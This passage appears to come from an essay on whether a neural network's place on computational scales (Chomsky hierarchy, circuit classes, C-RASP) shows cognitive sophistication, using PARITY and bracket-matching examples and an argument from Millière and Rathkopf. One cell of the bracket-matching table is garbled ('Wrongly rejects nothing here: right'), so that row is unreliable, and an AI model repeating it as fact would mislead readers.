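| Chomsky hierarchy | PARITY and the cups are level, and MAJORITY is above them |
| The circuit classes AC0, TC0 and NC1 | PARITY and MAJORITY are level, and the cups are above them if TC0 and NC1 differ |
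| Whether a C-RASP program exists | MAJORITY has a program, and PARITY and the cups do not |

The scales accurately measure the memory a machine needs, the depth of a circuit, and what a particular method of counting can do. None was meant to measure psychological sophistication. *How (not) to Talk to a Plant* applies automata theory to carnivorous and touch-sensitive plants, and finds that modelling the Venus flytrap requires a machine with a limited ability to count. It argues that this encourages a cognitive explanation of the plant's behaviour but does not guarantee one. A network's place on a computational scale is similarly weak evidence that it has anything Morgan would have called a higher faculty.

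A more modest ordering ranks one method above another for the same task if the first is right on every input where the second is right, and on some further inputs too. This has the advantage of not rewarding resemblance to humans. Millière and Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", their term for assuming that a method cannot be genuine competence if it differs from ours. They argue that generality and flexibility matter instead, so a network can be competent if it adds by a general method that humans don't use, but not if it looks sums up in a giant table.

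| Method | "(())" | "())(" | Six opening brackets, then six closing ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored list of matched strings, up to length ten | Right | Wrongly rejects nothing here: right | Wrong |
| Comparing totals | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Matching brackets | Right | Right | Right |

Bracket matching ranks above both of the other methods. Neither the stored list nor the comparison of totals ranks above the other, because each succeeds in some cases where the other fails. Two fully general methods, such as keeping a running balance and removing adjacent pairs, rank equally even if they work very differently inside. This gives a partial ordering of the methods for each task, but no way to compare a method for matching brackets with a method for adding.

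Architecture still matters because upper bounds on what a network can compute can rule out some explanations of its abilities. Khavari and colleagues proved that no weights let their combined network compute PARITY at every length. Although the network was perfect on 8-bit PARITY, it therefore cannot have learned a fully general method for tracking parity, and we can conclude this without inspecting it. Fitzpatrick's remark about the size of a fruit fly's brain relies on the same kind of reasoning.

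Such a bound shows that a network with limited precision must eventually fail, but not that it was using a lookup table on short strings. The network could be keeping a count that becomes unreliable only after many steps, much as a person might lose count of a long list.
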